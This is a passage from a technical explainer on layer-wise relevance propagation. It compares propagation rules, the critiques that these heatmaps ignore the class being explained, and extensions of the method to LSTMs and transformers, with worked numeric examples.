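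Deng and colleagues prove their DeepLIFT result for one layer at a time, so they left DeepLIFT and LRP out of their 2023 numerical check. The 2020 paper tested DeepLIFT layer by layer, using only the first- and second-order terms. The formula differed from the actual scores by 2.35% on a small fully connected network with sigmoid activations and by 32.76% on a convolutional one. The paper attributes most of this gap to the missing higher-order terms.

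## Why are other propagation rules mixed with the epsilon rule?

In a ReLU network, LRP-ε with a small ε gives nearly the same scores as Gradient × Input, so it is about as noisy. In very deep networks, the gradient changes so erratically from one input to the next that researchers call it shattered. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) applied LRP-0 to every layer of VGG-16 and got heatmaps so intricate that they considered them hard to compare or analyse further.

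A larger ε removes some of this noise, but it also absorbs relevance. Other LRP rules instead limit the influence of negative contributions, and they can conserve relevance when there are no biases. Practitioners usually apply these rules in the lower layers of image networks and LRP-ε near the output.

### Rules that favour positive contributions

The γ rule (LRP-γ) multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ before it splits the relevance:

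R_i←j = a_i (w_ij + γ w_ij⁺) / Σ_k a_k (w_kj + γ w_kj⁺) · R_j

Here w⁺ equals w if w is positive and 0 otherwise. Negative contributions keep their size but have less weight relative to the enlarged positive ones. With γ = 0, the formula is LRP-0.

The αβ rule, from Bach and colleagues' original paper, splits the positive and negative contributions separately. If P_j is the sum of neuron j's positive contributions and N_j the sum of its negative ones, an input with a positive contribution receives

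R_i←j = α · (a_i w_ij / P_j) · R_j

and an input with a negative contribution receives

R_i←j = −β · (a_i w_ij / N_j) · R_j

The user chooses α ≥ 1 and β ≥ 0 with α − β = 1, so the messages sum to R_j when the neuron has contributions of both signs. Common choices are α = 2 with β = 1, and α = 1 with β = 0. The second choice, called the z+ rule, ignores negative contributions. The γ rule approaches the z+ rule as γ goes to infinity.

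The next table shows how much relevance a neuron with a relevance of 1 passes to each of its two inputs, first when their contributions nearly cancel and then when the negative contribution is tiny.

| Rule | Contributions 5 and −4.99 | Contributions 5 and −0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 500 and −499 | 1.002 and −0.002 |
| γ = 1 | 2.00 and −1.00 | 1.001 and −0.001 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 2 and −1 | 2 and −1 |
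| z+ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

All three alternatives prevent the very large messages. But the αβ rule with β = 1 always gives the negative contributions a total of −1, even when they are close to zero. With the γ rule, the total depends on their size, which seems a clear advantage.

The γ formula assumes that the activations a_i are never negative, as after a ReLU. Its denominator can become zero when a neuron's pre-activation is negative. For example, contributions of 4 and −5 sum to −1, but γ = 0.25 raises the 4 to 5, and the sum becomes zero. Extra weight on positive connections can thus cause the numerical problems that developers reported for ResNet50.

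### One output, five divisions

The network in the running example has inputs x_1 = 2 and x_2 = 1, hidden activations h_1 = x_1 + x_2 = 3 and h_2 = x_1 − x_2 = 1, and an output of h_1 − h_2 = 2. The z+ rule excludes h_2 at the output because its contribution is negative, and assigns the whole relevance of 2 to h_1. Since h_1 received 2 from x_1 and 1 from x_2, x_1 gets a relevance of 1.33 and x_2 gets 0.67.

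With γ = 1, the contributions to the output become 6 and −1, and the hidden neurons get relevance of 2.4 and −0.4. Neuron h_1 passes 1.6 to x_1 and 0.8 to x_2. Neuron h_2 has adjusted contributions of 4 and −1, so it passes −0.53 to x_1 and 0.13 to x_2.

| Rule in both layers | x_1 | x_2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| γ = 0.25 | 0.61 | 1.39 | 2 |
| γ = 1 | 1.07 | 0.93 | 2 |
| z+ | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
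| α = 2, β = 1 | −1.33 | 3.33 | 2 |

(The last row needs an extra convention. The neuron h_1 has no negative contributions, so the αβ rule would pass on twice its relevance. The table uses the z+ rule for that neuron.)

All of these rows sum to 2, so conservation can't be used to choose between them. Removing x_1 lowers the output by 1 and removing x_2 lowers it by 2, so the leave-one-out scores rank x_2 first. The z+ rule reverses that ranking. Part of the effect of x_2 comes from reducing h_2, which contributes negatively to the output, and a rule that ignores negative contributions can't include this effect in x_2's score.

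### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues presented their rules as heuristics. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) later offered a derivation, which starts from the first-order Taylor expansion of a function around a reference point x̃:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σ_i (x_i − x̃_i) · ∂f/∂x_i(x̃)

If x̃ is a root point, meaning f(x̃) = 0, the terms of the sum divide the output among the features. Ideally, the root point would be the same picture with only the object removed.

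It is hard to find such a point for a whole network. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, point out that many root points exist, that few of them resemble real data, and that the gradient there may be shattered. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands the relevance of one neuron at a time. It assumes that this relevance is the neuron's activation times a constant, R_j = a_j c_j. On the active side of a ReLU this is a linear function of the neuron's inputs, so the expansion is exact and gives

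R_i←j = (a_i − ã_i) · w_ij · c_j

where ã is a root point for the neuron. Each choice of root point produces a propagation rule. The neuron h_2 = x_1 − x_2 is zero wherever its two inputs are equal, so it has many root points. These four divide its activation of 1 in different ways:

| Root point | Share of x_1 | Share of x_2 | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | −1 | LRP-0 |
| (0.67, 0.67) | 1.33 | −0.33 | γ = 1 |
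| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | z+ |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | w² |

The z+ rule lowers only the inputs with positive weights until the neuron's output reaches zero, so the other inputs receive no relevance. The w² rule uses the nearest root point, whatever its values, and splits relevance in proportion to the squared weights.

LRP-ε also fits the scheme, but its reference point is not quite a root, because the rule shrinks all inputs by the same factor and stops before the neuron's activation reaches zero. With ε = 0.5, the reference point for h_2 is (0.67, 0.33), where the neuron still has an activation of 0.33, the share that ε absorbs.

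Samek and colleagues attribute cleaner heatmaps to closer root points. LRP-0 compares the activations with the origin, which is usually far from any real data, whereas the ε and γ rules use closer points. This is a reasonable argument for preferring one rule over another, but it leaves a lot of freedom in choosing the root point, since the table alone has four valid ones for a neuron with two inputs.

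The assumption that c_j is constant is the weak part of the derivation. In the running network, the z+ rule gives h_1 a relevance of 2, so c_1 is 2/3, and treating it as constant gives the scores of 1.33 and 0.67. But the relevance of h_1 is the whole output, which equals 2x_2 near this input. Expanding the actual relevance would give x_1 a score of 0 and x_2 a score of 2. Samek and colleagues argue that c_j depends on the activations only through nested sums, which dilute the effect of any single activation. Their argument is more plausible for a layer with thousands of neurons than for the two in this example.

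*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) adds the condition that the root point must lie in the same linear region as the input, where the gradient is constant, because otherwise the approximation error is not bounded.

### Different rules at different depths

Early applications of LRP used one rule throughout the network. Later ones assign rules by depth, a scheme known as a composite. Image networks usually begin with convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and end with fully connected layers, where each neuron receives input from every neuron below. Samek and colleagues give reasons for treating these parts differently:

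| Part of the network | Usual rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layers near the output | LRP-0 or LRP-ε | The remaining function is simple, so noise is low and the signs of the evidence are meaningful |
| Convolutional layers | γ or αβ | With many stacked layers, it is hard to isolate the positive or negative effect of a single pixel |
| First layer | zB, w² or flat | Pixel values can be negative after rescaling, which the γ and αβ rules don't expect |

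The zB rule takes the lowest and highest possible pixel values into account, and the flat rule divides relevance equally among a neuron's inputs.

Until 2019, the case for composites rested mostly on how the heatmaps looked. Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured the share of positive relevance that fell inside the box around the labelled object, then divided it by the box's share of the image area. A uniform heatmap gets a ratio of 1. They tested CaffeNet on PASCAL VOC 2007 and the deeper VGG-16 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

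| Rules | CaffeNet, PASCAL VOC | VGG-16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Composite: LRP-0 or LRP-ε, then α = 2, then flat | 2.72 | 1.90 |
| α = 2, β = 1 throughout | 1.84 | 1.70 |
| z+ throughout | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| LRP-0 throughout | 2.13 | 1.35 |

The composite did best on both tests. LRP-0 came second of these four on CaffeNet but last on VGG-16. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute this drop to gradient shattering in the deeper network. They left LRP-ε out of the comparison because its results were identical to LRP-0's. The αβ rules did worse on PASCAL VOC, where many pictures show several kinds of object, because they tend to highlight every object regardless of the class. The two tests differ in both network and data, so we can't separate these explanations by comparing them.

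The composite does better than using α = 2 in every layer mainly on small objects. Averaged over all ImageNet pictures, the unweighted share of relevance inside the bounding box was 71.4% for the composite and 70.6% for α = 2.

This measure also rewards a heatmap for marking the object even when the network relied on something else. An accurate heatmap of the horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag would have scored badly. Kohlbrenner and colleagues anticipated this and covered either the object or its surroundings with the average colour of the training images. For the same area, covering the object lowered the output more than covering the surroundings, so on average their networks did rely on the object. The results are decent evidence for composites in image networks of this type.

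The best choice of rules seems to vary between networks. Samek and colleagues report that LRP-ε works well on a convolutional network that classifies text, and that the z+ rule did better than a composite, which applies different rules to different layers, on a network that answers questions about synthetic scenes. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, they suggest starting with the z+ rule in every hidden layer, partly because it has no parameter to tune.

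### How positive-only rules lose the class

That default is hard to recommend. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) proved that, under mild conditions, the heatmaps of the z+ rule depend less and less on the later layers, which decide between the classes, as a network gets deeper.

In the running network, the z+ rule makes h_1 split its relevance 2 to 1 between x_1 and x_2, while h_2 sends all of its relevance to x_1. For this input, x_1 gets between 67% and 100% of any positive relevance that reaches the hidden layer, whichever class it came from. If we insert a layer of two neurons above the hidden layer, one dividing its relevance 75 to 25 between h_1 and h_2 and the other 25 to 75, the share of x_1 must lie between 75% and 92%. Each further layer of this kind halves the range. After ten layers, the range is about 0.03 percentage points wide, so the heatmap is practically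 the same for every class.

The z+ rule generally multiplies relevance by one matrix per layer, and these matrices have no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues showed that a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same heatmap. Explaining a different class can then change only the heatmap's scale or sign. Negative entries can prevent this, because they allow contributions to cancel in different ways for different classes.

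Their experiments compared the heatmaps for the correct class and a random class on 200 ImageNet pictures, using SSIM, a structural similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. The affected methods scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In one example, the z+ heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on VGG-16 were nearly indistinguishable.

They also ran a test, proposed by Adebayo and colleagues in 2018, that replaces the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checks whether the heatmap changes. If the heatmap stays the same while the network's answers turn to nonsense, it can't explain those answers. The same group of methods failed this test.

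The objection applies to the LRP rules to different degrees:

| Rule | Does it lose information from later layers? |
|---|---|
| z+ | Yes, by proof and in experiments |
| α = 2, β = 1 | Yes in experiments, though the proof doesn't cover it |
| α = 5, β = 4 | Less on VGG-16, still considerably on ResNet-50, and the heatmaps are noisy |
| Composite of LRP-0 and αβ | Partly |
| LRP-0 | No |

Composites keep some class information because they apply LRP-0 to the fully connected layers. On VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues found that these layers could change which regions of the heatmap were strong, but not the fine detail within a region. On ResNet-50, the composite lost information across the whole image. That network has a single fully connected layer, and the averaging step before it sends the same signal to every position. The study did not test the γ rule, which should lie between LRP-0 and the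 z+ rule, depending on γ.

The objection doesn't apply to LRP-ε with a small ε, for the same reason it doesn't apply to LRP-0, because in a ReLU network the rule is nearly Gradient × Input. The proof doesn't apply to a larger ε either, since contributions keep their signs. But this doesn't make the heatmaps useful for telling classes apart. On a picture of a cat and a dog, Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that LRP-0 used throughout VGG-16 highlighted much the same areas for both animals, while the composites separated them. They judged this by eye on noisy heatmaps, so the finding is compatible with the lower SSIM values. It explains why people still use composites even though they lose some information.

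Sixt and colleagues suggest that the problem went unnoticed because common image benchmarks mostly show one object per picture. They concede that it may be harmless in some applications. In brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, for example, local low-level features may be enough to predict the disease, and the scans contain little conflicting evidence.

### Replies to the randomization test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped develop LRP, argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the randomization test is a poor way to rank methods. LRP and Guided Backpropagation, a method that discards negative signals during the backward pass, did worse than gradient methods in that test. But when the researchers replaced the highest-scoring regions of a picture with blurred copies, LRP and Guided Backpropagation predicted the drop in the network's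 output much better.

Part of their answer is that noise scores well on the test. Two unrelated noise patterns have almost no covariance, so their SSIM is close to zero, and a method that returned random scores would get an excellent result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so gradient methods get an unearned advantage.

Randomizing the upper layers also leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no upper layer can respond to it, trained or random, and a correct heatmap leaves the grass blank in both cases. Regions with large activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues consider a neuron with random weights that receives two groups of equally many activations, one group at least ten times as large as the other. They show that if the larger group's total contribution is positive, the smaller group has at most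 about a 3% chance of contributing more. In ResNet-34, skip connections copy a layer's input past the layer. Randomizing one layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the originals, so the heatmap should stay similar too.

They also cite other critics, who found that results depend on the task and on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. Integrated Gradients, for instance, passes only when the comparison keeps the signs.

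These are good reasons not to treat a lower SSIM as a sign of a better explanation, and Binder and colleagues still accept the test as a yes-or-no check for whether the weights have any effect. But their replies don't fully answer the objection that the heatmaps are insensitive to class. Sixt and colleagues left every weight in place when they switched from the correct class to a random one, so the effects of randomizing a network can't explain why the heatmaps stayed the same. The proof about the z+ rule also stands. And the LRP heatmaps that Binder and colleagues use to illustrate their argument on VGG-16 come from a composite with LRP-0 in the fully connected layers, and the objection applies less to that composite.

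*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts that many of these heatmaps barely react to the weights, and proposes reading them as showing the input information that the network used, not as a score for each input. Under that reading, the heatmaps may still help to find shortcuts such as the copyright tag, but it would require dropping the claim that the scores divide f(x) among the pixels.

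### Deriving the αβ rule from a game

Deep Taylor decomposition justified the z+ rule but did not provide a derivation of the αβ rule for β > 0. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) derives that rule for ReLU networks, using a game in which two players move from the output towards the inputs.

At each neuron, the player whose turn it is picks a neuron in the layer below. The value of a move is the logarithm of that neuron's contribution, and the player also earns a bonus for randomness, measured by the entropy of the choice. At the standard bonus strength, the best strategy is to pick each neuron with probability proportional to its contribution. For contributions of 2 and 1, the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, the same fractions the z+ rule gives. Negative weights form a separate stream, and a move along a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. The parameters α and β set how much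 each stream counts. An input's relevance is the weighted share of paths that reach it on the first player's turn minus the weighted share that reach it on the opponent's, all multiplied by f(x).

The derivation explains what the αβ rule computes and shows how to vary the rule in a controlled way. For example, halving the strength of the entropy bonus changes the fractions from 2/3 and 1/3 to 0.8 and 0.2. This freedom also limits how well the derivation justifies the αβ rule, because the rule appears only at one particular strength and nothing about the network requires that value.

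The paper also compares trained and randomized networks, as the randomization test does, and finds that their distributions of paths differ clearly even where their heatmaps look alike. So the backward pass changes with the weights, but adding up the paths that arrive at each pixel hides some of that change. This finding is useful only to someone who can inspect the paths as well as the heatmap.

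### Bounds on averaged heatmaps

The 2025 paper on value bounds by Binder and colleagues studies the average of many heatmaps, such as those for copies of a medical image with slightly different colours. For both LRP and gradients, the average over m copies approaches its expected value at the usual rate of 1/√m. The methods differ in the constant, which depends on how widely a single score can vary. The bound on this range grows with the size of the network's weights for gradients and LRP-ε, but depends only on β and the number of layers n for the αβ rule.

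With β = 0, every score lies between 0 and 1 times the starting relevance. The paper's formula then requires 738 copies to bring a feature's average within 0.05 of its expected value with 95% probability. This is a weak guarantee for a single pixel, because the average score in a picture of 224 × 224 pixels is only 0.00002. With β > 0 the bound on the range is

2ⁿ⁻¹ · (1 + 2β) · (1 + β)ⁿ⁻¹

For β = 1 and 16 layers, this is about 3.2 billion, so the guarantee has no practical value in that case even though it doesn't depend on the weights.

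Binder and colleagues propose that this independence explains why LRP heatmaps change so little when the weights are randomized. It can be only part of the explanation, because two heatmaps can satisfy the same bound on the size of their scores while highlighting entirely different pixels. The proof by Sixt and colleagues explains the similarity more directly by showing that the z+ heatmaps approach the same pattern.

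## How is relevance propagated through transformers and gated networks?

The rules so far apply to neurons that add up terms, each of which depends on a single input. Networks that process text also multiply activations by each other. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also contain softmax and normalization layers, where every output depends on every input. These operations need their own rules.

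A product is the simplest example of how Gradient × Input can fail to conserve relevance. If p = a · b, the derivative with respect to a is b, so a gets the score a · b. The factor b gets the same score, and the total is 2p. If a and b are themselves products, the total doubles again. LRP researchers have restored conservation both by assigning all the relevance to one factor and by assigning half to each.

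### Gates in LSTMs

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running memory, the cell state c. At step t it computes

c_t = i_t · z_t + f_t · c_{t−1}

where z_t is the new content, the input gate i_t sets how much of it enters the memory, and the forget gate f_t sets how much of the old memory stays. Each gate is a sigmoid neuron with a value between 0 and 1. An output gate later multiplies what leaves the cell.

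*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* gives all the relevance of the product of a gate and a signal to the signal and none to the gate. Suppose the new content z_t is 0.8 with an input gate of 0.9, and the old memory c_{t−1} is 1 with a forget gate of 0.5. The cell state is 0.72 + 0.5 = 1.22. If its relevance is also 1.22, LRP-0 splits it between the two products, so z_t receives 0.72 and c_{t−1} receives 0.5.

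The chapter's informal argument is that the designers of the LSTM meant gates to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves. It also offers a derivation from deep Taylor decomposition, which models the relevance of the product as

sigmoid(z_g) · tanh(z_s) · constant

where z_g and z_s are the pre-activations of the gate and the signal. A sigmoid is never zero, so the product is zero only where z_s = 0. At any such root point the slope with respect to z_g is zero too, because it contains the factor tanh(0). Only the signal has a first-order term, so it takes everything.

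This derivation depends on the sigmoid. A plain product a · b is also zero at a = 0, but expanding around that point gives all the relevance to a instead. Even for an LSTM, the rule has a drawback, because a word such as "not" gets no relevance if it affects the output only by closing a gate. The chapter also covers changes to the LSTM, including its gates, that make its predictions easier to explain.

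### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words, pieces of words or image patches, and represents each token as a vector. Attention layers move information between tokens, and feed-forward networks (MLPs) between these layers process each token separately. Each attention layer and MLP adds its output to the token's vector through a residual connection, and normalization layers keep the vectors at a steady scale.

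The linear layers and residual additions are ordinary sums, so LRP-0 and LRP-ε apply to them directly. Normalization, attention and the activation functions in the MLPs need separate treatment.

### Normalization with a constant scale

The core of LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the activations and divides by their standard deviation:

y_i = (x_i − E[x]) / √(δ + Var[x])

The small constant δ prevents division by zero. (It is usually written ε, but it has nothing to do with the ε in LRP.) Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved that Gradient × Input loses nearly everything here:

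Σ_i R(x_i) = δ / (δ + Var[x]) · Σ_i R(y_i)

With a variance of 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, about a millionth of the relevance passes through the layer, because doubling all the activations barely changes the output and the sum of the Gradient × Input scores measures this kind of change. Relevance that bypasses the layer through a residual connection doesn't shrink, so losing relevance in the layer also distorts how it is divided between the two paths.

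LayerNorm behaves similarly to the saturated tanh neuron. If we scale the input up from zero, LayerNorm's output rises almost to its final value while the standard deviation is still tiny, and then stays flat. The slope at the actual input is therefore close to zero, although the average slope between zero and that input is not.

Ali and colleagues treat the scale 1/√(δ + Var[x]) in layer normalization as a constant, which makes the layer linear, so the rule for linear layers applies. For activations of 3 and 1, the mean is 2, the variance is 1 and the outputs are 1 and −1. With the scale held constant, the first output is (x_1 − x_2)/2, which gives scores of 1.5 for x_1 and −0.5 for x_2. The same rule works for RMSNorm, a common variant that skips the mean and divides by the root mean square.

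Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derive the rule by expanding the layer around an all-zero input, where the activations have no first-order effect on each other's outputs. This justification is fairly weak because it depends on choosing a point where those effects vanish, and they can be large at the actual input. For example, if RMSNorm receives activations of 3 and 4, its first output is 0.85. Setting the second activation to zero raises that output to 1.41, but the rule assigns the second activation no relevance for that output.

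### Attention weights held constant

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value for each token. To update one token, it compares that token's query q with every key k_i to get a score s_i. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights p_i that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

o = Σ_i p_i v_i, with p = softmax(s) and s_i = q · k_i

Tokens can influence an attention head's output in two ways. They supply the values, and they determine the attention weights through the queries and keys.

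Ali and colleagues hold the weights constant, as they do with the scale in LayerNorm. What remains is a linear layer with weights p_i:

R(v_i) = (p_i v_i / o) · R(o)

The formula applies to each entry of the value vector, and a token's value receives relevance from every output it contributes to. Queries and keys receive no relevance. Achtibat and colleagues call this method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. It works like the LSTM gate rule, with the attention weight as the gate and the value as the signal.

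### Attention weights with relevance of their own

AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, also sends relevance to the queries and keys. It first splits the output among the terms p_i v_i, as LRP-0 does, and then divides each term's relevance equally between its two factors:

R(p_i) = ½ · (p_i v_i / o) · R(o)

The value v_i gets the same amount. If the values are vectors, p_i collects this relevance from all their entries.

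The equal split can be derived from Shapley values with a zero baseline. The product is zero if either factor is set to zero, so by symmetry each factor receives half of the product, whatever the factors' sizes.

The relevance of the weights then has to pass through the softmax:

R(s_i) = s_i · (R(p_i) − p_i · Σ_k R(p_k))

This is Gradient × Input applied to the softmax, as Arras and colleagues show, and it doesn't conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by noting that a softmax over N scores outputs 1/N even when every score is zero, so it behaves as if it had a bias, and a bias may absorb relevance. The scores are products of queries and keys, so the equal split applies to them too.

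Earlier methods tried to conserve relevance at the softmax, either by passing it straight through or by dividing the bias's share equally among the scores. Both can assign relevance to a score of zero, which the layer below can't divide sensibly. For example, if a score of zero comes from contributions of 5 and −5 and gets a relevance of 0.25, an ε of 10⁻⁶ produces relevance messages of more than a million. When Achtibat and colleagues explained an answer about Mount Everest by the language model LLaMa 2-7b, relevance ranged from −4 to 4 under AttnLRP and CP-LRP. Under either of the earlier softmax rules, it ranged from about −10¹⁵ to 10¹⁵, and the heatmaps looked like random noise.

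### One attention step in numbers

This example has one query and two tokens, and each query, key and value is a single number. The query is 1, the keys are 1.099 and 0, and the values are 2 and −2. The scores are then 1.099 and 0, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. We set the output's relevance to 1 as well.

Under CP-LRP, the values get 1.5 and −0.5. Under AttnLRP, they get half as much, 0.75 and −0.25, and the two weights get the same amounts. The relevance of the weights sums to 0.5, so the softmax rule gives the first score

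1.099 · (0.75 − 0.75 · 0.5) = 0.412

and the second score zero. The query and the first key each get half of the 0.412.

| | Gradient × Input | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First value | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Second value | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Query | 0.824 | 0 | 0.206 |
| First key | 0.824 | 0 | 0.206 |
| Second key | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 2.648 | 1 | 0.912 |

The Gradient × Input attributions sum to far more than the output. The excess of 1.648 is twice the covariance between the scores and the values, computed using the attention weights as probabilities. Ali and colleagues prove a general version of this result and note that the covariance is unlikely to be zero in practice, because scores and values come from the same tokens.

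CP-LRP conserves relevance but does not account for why the first token got more attention. If we set the query to zero, both attention weights become 0.5 and the output falls to 0. The query's leave-one-out score is therefore 1, while CP-LRP assigns it a relevance of 0 and AttnLRP assigns it 0.206.

CP-LRP works better on other inputs. If both values were 2, the output would be 2 whatever the weights. CP-LRP would assign relevance of 1.5 and 0.5 to the values, which accounts for the whole output. AttnLRP would still send half the relevance to the weights, where the softmax would absorb it, leaving only 0.75 and 0.25 for the values. The same loss occurs when one weight is close to 1, because the softmax is then saturated and its gradient vanishes. Achtibat and colleagues point out that relevance still reaches the input through the values in this case. However, only half of it does, and the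 loss compounds along paths through several such heads.

The relevance assigned by the softmax rule also changes when the same constant is added to every score. In the example, subtracting 1.099 from both scores makes them 0 and −1.099, which leaves the weights unchanged. But the relevance of 0.412 moves from the first score to the second, and so from the first key to the second. A bias in the layer that computes the keys can shift the scores in this way.

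Neither method is clearly right about attention, and which one does better in tests varies between model families. Unlike the other method, CP-LRP can't be used to study what queries and keys do, because it assigns them no relevance.

### GELU, SiLU and gated MLPs

Most transformers use GELU or SiLU activations in their MLPs. In their table of propagation rules, Jafari and colleagues treat both as the input z times a constant gate, which is Φ(z) for GELU and the logistic sigmoid of z for SiLU.

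Treating Φ(z) as a constant in GELU(z) = zΦ(z) replaces the local gradient with the average gradient, GELU(z)/z. We can also see this as the LSTM gate rule, with a gate computed from the signal itself. Ali and colleagues kept GELU's local gradient because they changed the propagation rules only for attention heads and LayerNorm.

Models of the LLaMA family multiply two projections of each token's vector in their MLPs:

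SiLU(W_1 x) · (W_2 x)

In a gated MLP, both factors carry content and either can be zero, so there is less reason to give all the relevance to the signal. AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between them. To compare the two methods on such models, Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP by holding the SiLU factor constant. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many MLPs and multiply the outputs of those MLPs by softmax weights, so the attention rules also apply to them.

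Achtibat and colleagues use LRP-ε for all linear layers in language models, where they saw no visible noise. Heatmaps for vision transformers, which process images as sequences of patches, were noisy, so for these models they use the γ rule outside the attention layers, with γ = 0.25 for convolutions and 0.05 for other linear layers. Their version of the γ rule boosts negative contributions instead of positive ones when the pre-activation is negative, which avoids the zero denominator that the simpler formula can produce. With γ = 0.25, contributions of 4 and −5 become 4 and −6.25, which add up to −2.25 instead of 0.

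### One backward pass with detached terms

Holding a term constant during backpropagation ("detaching" it in PyTorch) reproduced LRP at activation functions, and it also works for the other components, so none of these rules needs a separate relevance calculation. One backward pass, followed by multiplying the gradient by the input, gives the LRP scores. Square brackets in the next table mark the detached terms.

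| Component | Form used in the forward pass |
|---|---|
| LayerNorm | (x_i − E[x]) · [1/√(δ + Var[x])] |
| Attention under CP-LRP | Σ_i [p_i] · v_i |
| Product under AttnLRP | ½ · a · b + [½ · a · b] |
| GELU | z · [Φ(z)] |
| SiLU | z · [sigmoid(z)] |
| Softmax under AttnLRP | unchanged |
| Linear layers and residual additions | unchanged |

In the first row, E[x] and Var[x] are again the mean and variance. The product rule is the least obvious. Its value is still a · b, but backpropagation differentiates only the first half, so the derivative with respect to a is ½ · b. If D is the derivative passed back to the product, multiplying by the input a gives a · ½ · b · D, which is half the relevance of the product.

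Ali and colleagues used this approach for attention and LayerNorm. Arras and colleagues extended it to AttnLRP and proved, rule by rule, that it gives the same scores as explicit propagation when ε is zero.

In the detached network, the scales, attention weights and activation gates are constants, so only sums and fixed multiplications remain. CP-LRP therefore treats the transformer as a linear model of its token vectors for this one input, and each score is a term w_i x_i of that model, as in the easy case at the start. Relevance is conserved, except for the part the biases absorb. Arras and colleagues suggest setting all biases to zero to check an implementation, since the scores should then sum to the logit. The linear model describes only this input because changing a token changes the constants, and the scores contain no information about that change.

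Arras and colleagues also found that, for AttnLRP, their code ran 1.83 to 1.98 times as fast on BERT-base, and 1.54 to 1.61 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B, as the explicit calculation in LXT, the library published with AttnLRP. LXT's documentation describes its explicit version as slow.

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies the one-pass form to transformers that forecast time series. It scores each input variable's importance by averaging the variable's absolute relevance over many samples. The paper describes this implementation as equivalent to LRP-ε up to a rescaling of each layer. This equivalence holds only when ε is negligible, because a larger ε shrinks each neuron's relevance by a different factor.

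### Relevance for positions

Attention on its own does not account for word order, so transformers add information about each token's position. Some add a position vector to the token's embedding, the vector that represents its content. The position vectors can be learned or built from sine and cosine waves. Many recent language models instead use rotary encodings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position.

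Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that earlier LRP methods for transformers overlooked this part of the input. They redefine the input as pairs of a token and its position, and give each part its own relevance. If a position vector P is added to an embedding E, LRP-ε splits the relevance of the sum z:

R(P) = P / (P + E + ε) · R(z)

For example, if one entry of the embedding is 2, the matching entry of the position vector is 1, and their sum has a relevance of 3, then the embedding entry gets a relevance of 2 and the position entry gets 1.

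Relevance can be assigned to rotary encodings by treating the rotation as a factor in a product and using the equal split from AttnLRP. In each layer, the rotation gets half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key. This requires relevance to reach the queries and keys, so it works with AttnLRP but not with CP-LRP.

Bakish and colleagues say that leaving positions out violates conservation when a model adds position vectors at the input, but this depends on where the calculation stops. Ali and colleagues stop at the sum of the embedding and the position vector, where no relevance has been lost. The position's relevance is lost only if the heatmap shows the embedding's share alone. The standard rules also conserve relevance at the rotation in rotary encodings, because a rotation is a linear layer with fixed weights and the rules assign all the relevance to the query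 or key. The new rules therefore mainly change which inputs receive relevance, which can still matter for a task that depends on word order.

They tested the method on language and vision models, including LLaMA 3, by removing tokens or patches in order of relevance and comparing heatmaps with the outlines of objects. They report that it significantly outperformed AttnLRP, and that in some cases positional relevance alone did better than leading methods. Their example heatmaps from positional relevance are less fragmented than AttnLRP's and cover more of the object.

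A token's final score is the sum of the positive parts of its content relevance and its positional relevance from all layers. So although the propagation rules conserve relevance, the heatmap generally doesn't sum to the output and can't show evidence against a prediction. A fair comparison with AttnLRP, whose scores are signed, has to separate the effect of the positional rules from that of dropping negative scores.

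### Rules for operations instead of layers

Detaching terms is simple, but someone has to find and rewrite the right lines of code for every new architecture. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, point out that LXT supports only a handful of model families and needs a modified copy of each model's code. Their alternative, DynamicLRP, attaches rules to basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. PyTorch records these operations in a computation graph during the forward pass so that it can compute derivatives. DynamicLRP follows the same graph backward and applies a relevance rule at each node, without changing the model.

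The difficulty is that the graph stores only what the derivatives need. The derivative of a + b is 1 for both inputs, so PyTorch doesn't keep a and b, but a relevance rule needs them to decide how to split the relevance. DynamicLRP handles this with a placeholder called a promise:

1. At the addition, it puts the relevance on hold and continues down the graph along both branches.
2. On each branch, it looks for an earlier operation whose output it can recover from stored data.
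3. It reapplies the operations in between to reconstruct a and b.
4. It computes the split and carries the relevance forward to the point that the search has reached.

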